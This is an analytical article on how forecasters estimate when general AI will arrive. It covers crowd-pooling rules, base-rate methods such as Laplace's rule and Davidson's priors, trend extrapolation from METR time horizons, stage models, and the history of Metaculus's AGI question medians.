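where the baseline is the uninformed estimate. The factor *d* depends on the number of forecasters. It is about 1.42 for three and approaches √3, or 1.73, for a large crowd. It gives the best worst-case guarantee among rules of this form, provided that information has diminishing returns, meaning roughly that one more person's knowledge is worth less when you already have other people's. The theorem is about estimates of a quantity under squared error, so using it for probabilities or dates requires a further assumption.

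People usually apply the rule to the logarithm of the *odds*, the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. Averaging log-odds is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds. Averaging Anna, Ben and Carla's log-odds separately at each date gives a median of 11.9 years and an interquartile range of 5.5 to 20.8. Extremizing away from 50% by a factor of 1.42 narrows the range to 7.1 to 18.0 years but leaves the median at 11.9, because it doesn't change a probability of 50%.

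A different baseline does move the median. If an uninformed person would give the event a 10% chance within 11.9 years, the same factor raises the pooled probability from 50% to 71%, which makes the median earlier. If the uninformed person would say 90%, the pooled probability falls to 29% and the median becomes later. Weather records provide the baseline for rain, but to set one for the first general AI system, forecasters would have to agree on a reference class, which is one of the main things they disagree about.

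### Tests on resolved questions

The test on 899 Metaculus questions that showed the benefit of recency weights also compared pooling rules. The table shows the results with those weights. It reverses the sign of the log score, so lower is better in both columns.

| Rule | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability | 0.122 | 0.392 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.381 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.116 | 0.370 |
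| Geometric mean of odds, extremized from 50% by 1.55 | 0.111 | 0.350 |
| Neyman–Roughgarden factor, from 50% | 0.111 | 0.351 |
| Neyman–Roughgarden factor, from 36% | 0.106 | 0.340 |

The geometric mean of odds beat the average probability, and extremizing improved it further. But the choice between the unextremized rules mattered less than the recency weights.

The extremized scores look better than a forecaster could have expected in advance. The analyst chose the factor of 1.55 because it gave nearly the best log score on these same questions. The 36% baseline is the share of the questions that resolved yes, which nobody knew beforehand, although this share seems to have been fairly stable over time. The Neyman–Roughgarden factor with a 50% baseline is the fairest of the three tests because its settings don't come from the outcomes, and it did about as well as the fitted factor.

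Critics reply that Metaculus's crowd used to be underconfident but has since become better calibrated, so extremizing would fix a mistake that forecasters no longer make. A rolling test that chose each factor from the previous 100 questions found almost no difference between extremized and ordinary forecasts over the latest 200 or so. Too large a factor can also do harm. On 847 questions, a factor of 2.5 improved the Brier score slightly, from 0.116 to 0.115, but worsened the log score from 0.370 to 0.386, because it made some wrong forecasts much too confident.

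The geometric mean's advantage seems to have shrunk too. On a more recent set of 330 questions, its Brier score was 0.090, compared with 0.091 for the median and 0.094 for the average probability. Extremizing has stronger support from a geopolitical tournament with 1,300 forecasters and 69 questions, where the extremized geometric mean of odds had the best Brier score. Forecasters in that tournament may have had more private information or been more cautious.

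People also disagree about what very low probabilities mean. *Average probabilities, not log odds* favors averaging the probabilities when someone hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another and doesn't know whom to trust. The average is 5.5%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives about 3.2%. Defenders of the geometric mean use a case where an outsider says 10% and a well-informed insider says either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. The average is about 5% both times, so it discards what the insider knows, while the geometric mean gives 1.0% in the first case and 0.3% in the second.

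Both sides are right about their own example. A very low probability should get a lot of weight if it comes from knowledge and little if it comes from overconfidence, but we can't check which it is for a breakthrough with few precedents.

### Recent work on robust and learned rules

In *Robust Aggregation of Quantile Statistics*, Song, Wang and Kong (2026) ask how to combine medians or intervals into a single number when nobody knows how the forecasters' information overlaps. They compare each pooling rule with an ideal forecaster who has everyone's information, and look for the one that falls least short in the worst case.

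Without further assumptions, no pooling rule is guaranteed to do better than ignoring the forecasts. Suppose two people each see the toss of a different coin, and the event happens if the results differ. Together they know the answer, but each can only forecast 50%, so no formula can recover the answer from their forecasts.

If information has diminishing returns, the best rule for medians is to average them and then move most of the way to the midpoint of the question's range. With *n* forecasters, the average gets a weight of 1/*n* and the midpoint gets the rest. If Anna, Ben and Carla's question had a range of 0 to 100 years, the rule would turn their average median of 28.9 years into 43.0. With a range of 0 to 200 years, the result would be 76.3. With 1,800 forecasters and a range from 2020 to 2199, the result would be close to 2110 almost regardless of their forecasts.

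Song and colleagues find that, with n forecasters, reported intervals improve the guarantee only if their stated coverage is below 1/√n. Interquartile ranges, which cover 50%, therefore help only with two or three forecasters, and 80% intervals never help. Intervals can still be useful to readers, because the result concerns a single best number, judged by squared error in the least favourable case, for a quantity with fixed limits. A date question with an open upper bound has no such limits. The result does show how little one can guarantee from medians and quartiles alone without knowing where the forecasters got their information.

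With enough resolved questions, researchers can learn the weights instead. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) did this for 70 AI forecasters in 16 groups, each with more than 1,000 shared yes-or-no subquestions. In 11 groups, a learned linear pool of two weaker forecasters matched or beat the strongest individual. Adding more forecasters did not consistently help. The method depends on training questions similar to the ones being forecast, so there is little to train it on when the question is about the first general AI system.

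### Why these tests do not settle the rule for AGI

Most of these tests used yes-or-no questions, which cannot distinguish between all the rules. Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla give probabilities of 86%, 39% and 10% that the breakthrough will happen within ten years. The average is 45%, the geometric mean of the odds gives 43%, and the median is 39%. Even with this much disagreement, it would take many questions to tell these rules apart by their scores.

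Suppose the three forecasters each give a full probability distribution over dates. The logarithmic pool of their densities gives a 58% chance of a breakthrough within ten years, and quantile averaging gives 21%. Yes-or-no questions can't be used to test quantile averaging, because they have no dates to average. They can be used to test the logarithmic pool only in its yes-or-no form, the geometric mean of the odds, which gives 43% here instead of 58%. Gneiting and Ranjan point out that nonlinear rules take different forms when applied to densities and to probabilities. The linear pool gives 45% either way, and this consistency is a good practical reason to use it for dates.

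The few tests with full distributions covered quantities such as inflation or Covid deaths, often only weeks or months ahead. People also disagree for different reasons over long horizons. On a question that resolves next month, one forecaster may have read a local newspaper that others missed, so extremizing can help. Forecasters of AGI mostly see the same benchmark results and company announcements, which weakens the case for extremizing. They disagree about what this evidence implies for the next few decades. The linear pool fits this situation better because it treats the forecasts as competing views of which at most one is likely to be right. But it produces a wide curve whose median may fall between those views.

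## How do forecasters reason about the timing of something that has not happened before?

Anna, Ben and Carla disagree because they assume different hazard rates, and no pooling rule can determine whose rate is right. To estimate such rates, real forecasters can count the years without a breakthrough, look at how long comparable projects took, extend a measured trend, divide the path into stages, search the resolution criteria for the condition that will take longest to meet, or follow people they trust.

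### Counting the years without a breakthrough

The simplest method uses only the fact that the event has not happened yet. It assumes that the event has the same unknown chance *p* of happening every year. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed treating all values of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely at the start. He used this to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far.

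For a known *p*, the chance of *n* years without the event is (1 − p)ⁿ. Averaging over all values of *p* gives

∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 1).

By the same calculation, the chance of *n* + *m* years without the event is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing this by 1/(n + 1) gives the chance that the next *m* years are uneventful if the first *n* were, which is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). The chance that the event happens in the next *m* years is therefore

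m/(n + m + 1).

AI became a research field at a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, so by 2026 there have been 70 years without AGI. Laplace's rule of succession then gives a 10/81, or 12%, chance of AGI in the next ten years. But a forecaster could also start counting in 2012, when a neural network won a major image recognition contest by a wide margin and many researchers turned to the methods behind today's systems. That leaves 14 years without AGI and raises the chance to 10/25, or 40%.

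| Start of the count | Chance in the next ten years | 25% date | Median | 75% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 12% | 2050 | 2097 | 2239 |
| 2012 | 40% | 2031 | 2041 | 2071 |

Counting from 2012 instead of 1956 moves the median by 56 years, and the rule doesn't specify which start date to use. Forecasters who count from 1956 treat the decades before 2012 as evidence that the problem is hard, while those who count from 2012 treat them as irrelevant, perhaps because researchers then lacked the computing power to succeed.

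The method is attractive because it needs no theory of how anyone will build AGI, and because it makes optimists explain why the next decade should differ from the previous seven. But under Laplace's rule, the median wait after *n* years without success is *n* + 1 years, so each uneventful year moves the median date two years later. A forecaster who counts from 2012 and gets a median of 2041 today would get 2043 next year.

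The starting assumption is also far too optimistic. Before any work has been done, the rule gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and a 91% chance within ten years. The ten-year figure changes with how long an attempt is assumed to last, to 83% for two years and 99% for one month. This choice matters much less after a long wait. Counting 70 failed years as 840 failed months only raises the chance of success in the next ten years from 12.3% to 12.5%.

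### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, keeps Laplace's approach but replaces its starting assumption. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since heard only how much work goes into AI each year and that nobody has built AGI. By AGI he means programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He then asks what chance this person should give to AGI by the end of 2036. The answer depends on four inputs:

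- The *trial* is the unit of effort, such as a year of research.
- The *first-trial probability* is the chance that the very first trial succeeds.
- The *number of virtual successes* sets how quickly failures lower the estimate.
- The *start* is the date from which failures count.

If the first-trial probability is 1/N and there is one virtual success, the chance of the event in the next *m* trials after *n* failures is

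m/(n + m + N − 1).

Laplace's rule is the special case where N is 2. The table applies the formula to the ten years from 2026, counting each year as one trial.

| First-trial probability | Counting from 1956 | Counting from 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 12% | 40% |
| 1/100 | 5.6% | 8.1% |
| 1/300 | 2.6% | 3.1% |
| 1/1000 | 0.9% | 1.0% |

The start date hardly matters when the first-trial probability is low, because a few more decades of failure should not surprise someone who expected AGI to take centuries. For the same reason, the failure to build AGI so far is only weak evidence that it won't be built soon. According to Davidson, people who put the chance of AGI by 2036 below about 5% must have expected from the outset that it would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

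The result depends most on the first-trial probability. With one virtual success, a value of 1/N means a 50% chance of success within the first N − 1 trials. Based on reference classes, Davidson prefers values between 1/1000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as his central estimate. The central estimate gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036, as estimated at the end of 2020.

Davidson chooses the number of virtual successes by asking which updates look reasonable. If the chance in the first year was 1/100 and a century passes without success, one virtual success lowers the estimate for the next year to 1/200. Using a tenth of a virtual success lowers it to 1/1100, which he considers too large a change, and using ten lowers it only to 1/110, which he considers too small. He settles on a range from 0.5 to 1, within which the choice makes little difference.

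The choice of trial matters more. Davidson also defines a trial as a fixed percentage increase in the total amount of AI research, or in the computing power used to train the largest systems. He expected both to grow quickly, so a disproportionate number of these trials fall in the years to 2036. His central estimate rises from 4% to 8% when trials are based on research, and to 15% when they are based on computing power.

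For his final estimate, he mixes the versions, adds some probability that AGI is impossible, and adjusts the weights for how well each version predicted that nobody would have built AGI yet.

| Input or result | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability per year | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Weight on a start in 2000 instead of 1956 | 0% | 15% | 80% |
| Initial weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
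| Initial weight on research | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight on computing power | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| **Chance of AGI by 2036** | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| **Chance of AGI by 2100** | 5% | 20% | 35% |

The alternative start date, 2000, is roughly when computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable. Davidson says he set the weights by intuition, so the calculation mostly shows what a forecaster's assumptions imply. Forecasters can still use it to catch assumptions that nobody would accept on reflection, such as the 50% chance that Laplace's rule gives for the first year.

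Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a visual guide to Davidson's framework, describes research as a sequence of Bernoulli trials, which are repeated attempts with the same chance of success. Real research doesn't work like this, because later attempts build on earlier ones. Davidson therefore compared his framework with models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. These models gave much lower chances at first, but after a few decades they agreed with his framework to within a factor of two, because under their assumptions only one step might remain by then.

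A more serious limitation is that the framework deliberately ignores how capable AI systems are, as if the forecaster had been in isolation since 1956. In 2021 Davidson thought this made its near-term probabilities too high, because the best systems were still far from AGI. As systems improve, ignoring their capabilities may instead make the probabilities too low.

### Choosing a reference class

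Davidson uses four reference classes to choose the first-trial probability.

| Reference class | First-trial probability | Davidson's view of its relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | above 1/3000; conservative estimate 1/300, optimistic 1/50 | Most informative |
| Technologies that transform work and society | below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
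| High-impact technologies that researchers were trying to build in 2020 | below 1/100, or more strictly 1/300 | Weakly informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | Least informative |

The first class includes 11 successful research efforts, which took a median of 75 years. Successes are easier to remember than failures, so a list like this makes ambitious research look easier than it is. Davidson tries to correct for this in his conservative estimate. But his figures for this class alone range from 1/3000 to 1/50. If we count from 1956, the formula above converts these to a 0.3% to 8% chance of AGI in the ten years from 2026.

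The second class is small because few technologies, and possibly none, have had as large an effect as AGI might have. Davidson assumes there have been two and spreads them over history in proportion to technological progress. The third class is a check on the method. If scientists are trying to build ten transformative technologies and the forecaster gives each a high probability, the forecaster also has to predict several revolutions per decade.

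Mathematical conjectures have the best data. The research group AI Impacts looked at how long notable conjectures stayed open and estimated that an unsolved one has about a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved in the next year. However, Davidson doubts that proving a conjecture is much like building AGI, so he gives this class the least weight. For breakthroughs, the classes with many resolved cases tend to be the least similar to the event being forecast.

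Even when the right reference class seems obvious, people can draw different conclusions from it. In August and September 2025, LEAP's panel forecast whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. These are seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes in 2000. Many of the panelists who gave low probabilities pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven in 25 years, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025).

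One solution in about 175 problem-years is a rate of about 1 in 175 per problem per year, almost the same as for other conjectures. Six open problems over the next 15 years amount to 90 problem-years, so at this rate the chance of at least one solution by 2040, with or without AI, would be about 40%. The median expert gave 60% for a solution with substantial help from AI, and a quarter of the experts gave less than 30%. Justifying a figure that low takes an argument beyond the base rate, for instance that the remaining problems are harder or that AI will contribute little.

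Some critics think reference classes cannot support long-range forecasts. In 2023 the newsletter Predictions objected that events such as existential catastrophes often have no base rate, and that forecasts of them resemble opinion polls. Davidson handles this problem for AGI by combining several weak comparisons and treating the result as a rough guide. That seems better than refusing to compare, since a forecaster who claims to use no reference class still has to choose a number.

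### Extending a trend to a threshold

Forecasters who extrapolate trends use evidence of progress, which base rates leave out. They find a measure that improves steadily, decide what level would amount to the breakthrough, and calculate when the trend will reach it.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, publishes one popular measure, the *time horizon*. An 80% time horizon of three hours means that a system succeeds 80% of the time on software tasks that take human experts three hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026. On 8 May METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

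If the horizon is now H and doubles every *d* months, it reaches a threshold T after

d × log₂(T/H) months.

The table starts from 3.1 hours and shows the wait in months for three assumed doubling times. A working year is 2,000 hours.

| Threshold | Doublings needed | Doubling every 4 months | Every 5 months | Every 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 1.4 | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| One working month | 5.8 | 23 | 29 | 35 |
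| One working year | 9.3 | 37 | 47 | 56 |
| Ten working years | 12.7 | 51 | 63 | 76 |

The wait is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings needed to reach the threshold, so the factor with the larger proportional uncertainty matters more. For a threshold of one working year, changing the doubling time from four to six months adds 19 months to the wait. With a doubling time of five months, changing the threshold from one working month to ten working years adds 34 months. Better measurements of the doubling time can't resolve a disagreement about what horizon would count as AGI. Some people doubt that any horizon on software tasks would be enough, in which case extending the trend can't give a date for AGI.

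The forecast date also depends on whether the doubling time changes. Suppose the horizon starts at three hours, the next doubling takes five months, and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The horizon then reaches one working month after 23 months and ten working years after 37, so the choice of threshold matters less than it would if doubling times were constant. But the doubling times add up to 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50 months, after which the horizon would be infinite. A forecaster who assumes this curve has set an end date before looking at how capable AI systems are, because the limit would still be 50 months if the horizon started at three seconds.

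Uncertainty about the slope can still matter. Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" model estimates when someone could afford the computing power needed to train transformative AI, which is AI with an impact like that of the Industrial Revolution. Her 2020 version put the chance of this happening by 2050 at about 46%. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* keeps her estimates of how much computing power is needed but replaces some other inputs with superforecasters' forecasts from the 2022 tournament, which lowers the chance to about 20%.

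The best argument for extrapolation is that it uses evidence about AI itself and makes short-term predictions that can be proven wrong within months. The usual worry is that the trend will change. An equally serious problem for dating AGI is that a smooth trend on software tasks may be of little use in predicting when AI will be able to assemble a model car, which the Metaculus question also requires.

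### Splitting the path into stages

A forecaster can also estimate how long each stage of the path will take and how it will affect the next. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, uses a model that works this way. The model's first version, from April 2025, forecast when a leading company would have a *superhuman coder*, an AI system that can do any coding task that the company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. One of its methods extended METR's trend until the time horizon was long enough for a superhuman coder.

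The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) covers the path from today's systems to superintelligence in a single model with three stages:

1. AI takes over coding. The stage ends with the *automated coder*, an AI good enough that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
2. AI takes over *research taste*, the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running.
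3. AI systems improve their successors until they are much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The stages are linked by feedback, because better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Small changes in this speed-up can move the date a lot. For example, if a stage needs ten years of research at today's pace, an average speed-up of 2 shortens it to five years, and one of 1.25 shortens it to eight. The December 2025 model put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the first version did. The AI Futures Project attributes much of the change to lower estimates of how much AI speeds up research before coding is fully automated.

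The first stage still needs a threshold, but nobody knows what time horizon corresponds to an automated coder. In 2026 the project therefore added other measures, including *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. One of its forecasters estimated that uplift is 2 today and would be 20 for an automated coder, and that the amount above 1 doubles every five months. That amount would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Raising the threshold from 20 to 32 adds less than four months.

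Coding uplift has a clearer threshold than the time horizon, but its present level is hard to measure. A METR study found a speed-up as low as 1.04, although METR thought its figures were too low, while an internal survey at Anthropic in April 2026 gave an average of 4. The same calculation gives 45 months starting from 1.04 and 13 months starting from 4.

A blogger who writes as titotal published a detailed critique of the first version of the model. The AI Futures Project replied in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, defending this type of forecasting but accepting several objections. It agreed that a graph it had posted online did not closely represent the model's typical trajectories. It dropped one of its arguments for expecting ever shorter doubling times, and accepted that its forecast for one benchmark was inconsistent with its forecast for time horizons.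 It also paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes.

The exchange shows that stage models let critics find and attack individual assumptions, which they can't do when a forecaster simply says "2032". But a model can still omit something important after many such corrections. The project's own forecasters use their judgement to adjust the model's results for unknown mistakes and missing bottlenecks before publishing a forecast. In 2026, one of them lowered the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%, because the output seemed too confident.

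*Predictions* raises the broader objection that a forecast that depends on a chain of conditions can fail at any of them, and that long-range forecasts have many more conditions than short-range ones. If ten steps are independent and each has a 90% chance of success, the chance that all succeed is only 35%. But steps in a research program are rarely independent, because money, talent and computing power help with all of them. There may also be another route around a failed step. Multiplying many probabilities can therefore make a breakthrough look much less likely than it is.

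### Finding the slowest condition

A question resolves only when the last condition in its criteria is met. Suppose a question has three conditions, each with a 50% chance of being met by 2032. If they are independent, the chance that all three are met by then is 12.5%. If one breakthrough would satisfy all of them, the chance is 50%. Forecasters who consider only the typical condition will usually give a date that is too early.

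LEAP's question about AGI in 2026 requires a commercially available system that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in *every* mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each. The system may cost at most five times as much as human labour, and more than half of LEAP's panelists must agree that it exists. A single occupation in which AI falls short could delay the date until years after AI has transformed all the others.

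Sometimes the slowest condition is administrative. The Millennium Prize rules require at least two years between the publication of a solution and the award. For the only prize awarded by the time of the 2025 survey, the gap was more than seven years. Many forecasters in LEAP's survey who gave low forecasts concluded that the 2027 and 2030 deadlines were almost impossible to meet, however good AI became at mathematics. On a question about sales of drugs discovered by AI, one panelist similarly argued that 2027 was too soon because approval typically takes more than ten years.

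Forecasters may also need to consider whether a breakthrough could be measured. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a test in which an AI forecaster estimated the chance of halving the rate of respiratory infections in the US by 2040. The AI split the question into four requirements: effective products, fast enough development, widespread use, and data good enough to prove the reduction. The last is doubtful because the US does not routinely track colds across its population. The AI gave a 7% chance. A second AI gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%, depending on how she read the wording. These estimates are similar, but all three forecasters could have made the same mistake.

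Reading the criteria closely takes little effort and can rule out some dates however fast the technology advances. But the answer then depends on how someone will apply the wording. In the Millennium Prize survey, high and low forecasters were forecasting different events under the same title. High forecasters tended to count any meaningful acceleration of human work as "substantial" assistance, while low forecasters tended to require a contribution that people could not have made without AI.

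Forecasters don't always take wording this seriously. In a survey after the 2022 tournament, about 26% of the superforecasters gave AGI at least a 50% chance by 2070. Yet about 38% agreed that AGI "will arise within the next 50 years", a period that ends only two years after 2070. Among experts, the figures were 36% and 61%. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* calls these views inconsistent. The survey's probability question defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or something comparably profound, so some respondents may have had a weaker definition in mind when they answered the other question.

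### Deferring to the crowd

Forecasters can also start from what other people think. This is often sensible because someone who spends an hour on a question is unlikely to know more than hundreds of earlier forecasters combined. Hadshar, who wrote up the 2022 tournament's AI forecasts with the Forecasting Research Institute, quotes a team that recommended deferring "somewhat" to Metaculus and to people who had studied the subject at length. The team cited Metaculus's record of accuracy as one reason.

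A crowd reacts more slowly to new evidence when its members defer to the published median. Suppose everyone gives 60% weight to that median, which stands at 2036, and 40% to their own estimate. New evidence then moves everyone's own estimate to 2031. The median falls to 2034 after the first round of updates, 2032.8 after the second and 2032.1 after the third. A reader might mistake these moves for responses to three separate pieces of news.

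It also makes forecasters appear to agree more than they do. In the same example, individual estimates that span 20 years produce published forecasts that span only eight. If forecasters copy a number that already includes their own earlier forecast, they count the same evidence twice.

The tournament's results are consistent with some convergence of this kind. The standard deviation of superforecasters' median dates for advanced AI fell by 38% during the four months, while the AI experts' rose by 35%. There were only nine AI experts, so a few people could have caused the increase. The superforecasters may have learned from each other's arguments, or just moved towards each other's numbers. They had a reason to move towards each other's numbers on long-range questions, because the tournament used reciprocal scoring for these, which rewards people for predicting the forecasts of another skilled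 group.

### What forecasters' written reasons show

The Forecasting Research Institute has collected an unusual amount of evidence on how forecasters reason. In the 2022 tournament, 169 forecasters worked in teams, and each team summarised its members' main arguments. LEAP asks its panelists to explain their own forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that in the first three surveys, experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and wrote explanations averaging 92 words. Of the superforecasters' explanations, 47% were longer than 100 words, compared with 25% of the experts'.

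In the tournament, much of the disagreement about AGI was over how far back to look. One team described the main difference as "projecting from very recent trends compared to taking the long view". Members with short timelines pointed to the impressive models of the previous year or two. Those with long timelines replied that people had been making overoptimistic predictions about AI for about 75 years. Forecasters who use Laplace's rule face the same choice when they decide whether to start counting from 2012 or 1956.

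Team members also disagreed about the stages needed to reach AGI. Some thought larger models and more data could be enough, while others expected it to require at least one fundamental breakthrough. Formal base rates seem to have played a smaller part. One team quoted Davidson's 8% chance of AGI by 2036, but took it from a summary by the writer Holden Karnofsky that also listed expert surveys and Cotra's model, so the team was deferring to someone else as well as using a base rate.

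The link between methods and answers is clearer in LEAP, because its researchers compared the explanations of forecasters who gave high and low estimates. On the Millennium Prize question, high forecasters mostly ignored base rates or argued that AI had made them obsolete, and relied instead on AI's recent progress in mathematics, such as gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Low forecasters put more weight on the record of the prize problems and the rules for awarding the prize, and often thought that today's type of AI could not produce the necessary new concepts.

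The two sides also deferred to different authorities. High forecasters frequently cited the chief executive of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that the company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems. A low forecaster cited the president of the Clay Institute, who had said that AI was very far from saying anything serious about any of them. When forecasting AI's share of US electricity use, many panelists started from projections by institutions such as the Boston Consulting Group.

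The panel split over trend extrapolation in the same way on a question about how many scientific papers would involve AI. Those who gave high forecasts emphasised that the share had risen steeply since 1985, with most of the rise between 2015 and 2022. Those who gave low forecasts often questioned whether the trend was a good guide to the future.

We can't tell from the explanations whether a forecaster's method determines the answer, because people may settle on a date first and then look for arguments to support it. LEAP also describes how common an argument was with words such as "many" and "frequently" instead of counts, so we don't know what share of forecasters used each method. And people can reach the same number for different reasons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected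 junior hiring at large technology companies to stay low, but only some of the explanations cited AI as a cause.

In LEAP's survey of April and May 2026, the median expert expected the longest 80% time horizon to grow from the 1.5 hours shown at the survey's launch to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies a doubling time of about seven months. The median expert also expected the horizon to reach eight hours in 2030. That is only 1.2 more doublings, so the implied doubling time after 2026 is at least two and a half years. The two medians may come from different people, but together they don't look like the extension of a steady trend. Either many experts expected progress to slow sharply, or they answered differently when asked for a level than when asked for a date.

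## Where does a median around 2030 come from, and why does it keep moving?

In late October 2026, Metaculus showed a median of 8 November 2030 for the first general AI system, with quartiles of 26 March 2028 and October 2036. The median had been February 2033 in June, so it moved more than two years earlier in four months. A second Metaculus question, on the first "weakly general" AI system, had a median of 3 September 2027. Both dates depend on exactly what the system has to do.

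### The conditions

Anthony (2020) posed *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* in January 2020, seven months before the general question opened. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduces all of the general question's criteria in slightly older wording.

| | General AI | Weakly general AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio | Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver Loebner Prize |
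| Practical skill | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from human-readable instructions | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play |
| Knowledge or language | 90% average accuracy on a large set of exam-style questions | 90% on Winograd schemas |
| Coding or mathematics | 90% of the interview-level problems in the APPS coding benchmark, with one attempt each | A score at the 75th percentile of students in the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college admission test |

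In a Turing test, judges converse with a person and a machine and try to tell which is which. In an adversarial Turing test, the judges ask questions designed to expose the machine. The Loebner Prize was a contest for chat programs. A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun that only common sense can resolve.

Both questions also require a single, unified system. It must be able to explain its answers on the written tests and report on its progress while it builds the car or plays the game. A company can't qualify by bundling a chatbot with a separate robot controller.

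The written tests probably no longer delay the date for general AI. The exam questions and coding problems predate ChatGPT, and AI systems now do well on much harder material. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that by September 2026 AI systems had scored 94% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems.

The remaining conditions are the model car and the conversation. Robotics has lagged behind software, and assembling the car requires precise handling of many small parts. AI may already be able to pass the conversation test, but someone has to organise it, and companies have little commercial reason to build an AI that passes for a human under hostile questioning. Each condition needs to be met only once.

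The question can also resolve without a demonstration if the developers state confidently and credibly that their system could meet all the conditions. Alternatively, a committee of the question's author and two AI experts can resolve it by majority vote. In either case, the official date is the day someone first publicly described the system and its capabilities, so a committee that votes in 2032 could set the date at 2030.

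The obstacles for weakly general AI are more unusual. The SAT condition allows fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data, and a model trained on much of the internet has probably seen more. The game condition also limits how much the system can practice. Developers could meet these limits, but they would have to train a system with this question in mind. This may be why, in August 2025, the crowd put 2.3% of its probability beyond the end of the scale for weakly general AI and only 1.4% for general AI, although the scales end at almost the same time.

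Neither question measures whether AI can do most people's jobs. The general one requires a system to assemble a model car, which remote workers don't need to do, but it doesn't require the system to carry out a project lasting months or make a scientific discovery. So someone could expect AI to take over office work in 2028 and forecast 2034 for the general question, or expect that takeover in 2045 and forecast 2031, without contradiction.

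The two medians show roughly where a date around 2030 comes from. In October 2026, the crowd expected weakly general AI in about ten months and general AI about three years after that. The second question mainly adds the robot and the harder conversation. In October 2025, the gap between the medians was more than five and a half years.

### The dates since 2020

Archived copies of the general question give this history:

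| Copy from | Forecasters | 25% date | Median | 75% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 1,421 | June 2027 | November 2031 | April 2042 |
| December 2024 | 1,437 | July 2027 | January 2032 | April 2043 |
| February 2025 | 1,499 | October 2026 | April 2030 | April 2038 |
| August 2025 | 1,741 | November 2027 | July 2032 | December 2041 |
| October 2025 | about 1,800 | October 2028 | June 2033 | June 2045 |
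| March 2026 | about 1,800 | not recorded | September 2032 | not recorded |
| June 2026 | about 1,900 | March 2029 | February 2033 | June 2041 |
| October 2026 | about 1,900 | March 2028 | November 2030 | October 2036 |

An archived page can be older than its date stamp, and the number of forecasters is a better guide to its age. One copy of Metaculus's *When will the first general AI system be devised* is stamped November 2025 but lists 1,421 forecasters. The question already had 1,437 in December 2024, so the copy must predate that month. The forecaster counts in the last two rows are too rounded to tell the rows apart, but the number of comments rose from 654 in Metaculus's June list to 670 in its October list. The March figure comes from Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, which records the median but not the quartiles.

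The median moved later in four of the seven intervals and earlier in three. For almost two years, it stayed in the early 2030s without a clear direction, and even the large drop in autumn 2026 only brought it back to within seven months of its February 2025 date.

The question on weakly general AI followed a more regular pattern:

| Copy from | 25% date | Median | 75% date | Months from copy to median |
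|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | September 2025 | December 2026 | October 2029 | 24 |
| August 2025 | January 2026 | April 2027 | June 2030 | 20 |
| October 2025 | not recorded | October 2027 | not recorded | 24 |
| June 2026 | November 2026 | June 2028 | March 2032 | 24 |
| October 2026 | September 2026 | September 2027 | November 2029 | 10 |

For a year and a half, the Metaculus crowd's predicted date for weakly general AI stayed about two years away. By October 2026, it was ten months away.

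In the October figures, the 25% date is 23 September 2026, about a month before the copy's date stamp, so the crowd put a quarter of its probability on dates that had already passed. Some forecasters may think that an existing system will turn out to qualify, which the question allows. Others may simply not have updated their forecasts. If we rule out the past dates and spread the remaining probability evenly between the published quartiles, the median moves from September 2027 to about November 2028, which is two years away again. The apparent break in the pattern could therefore be partly due to stale forecasts, or to a copy that is older than its stamp.

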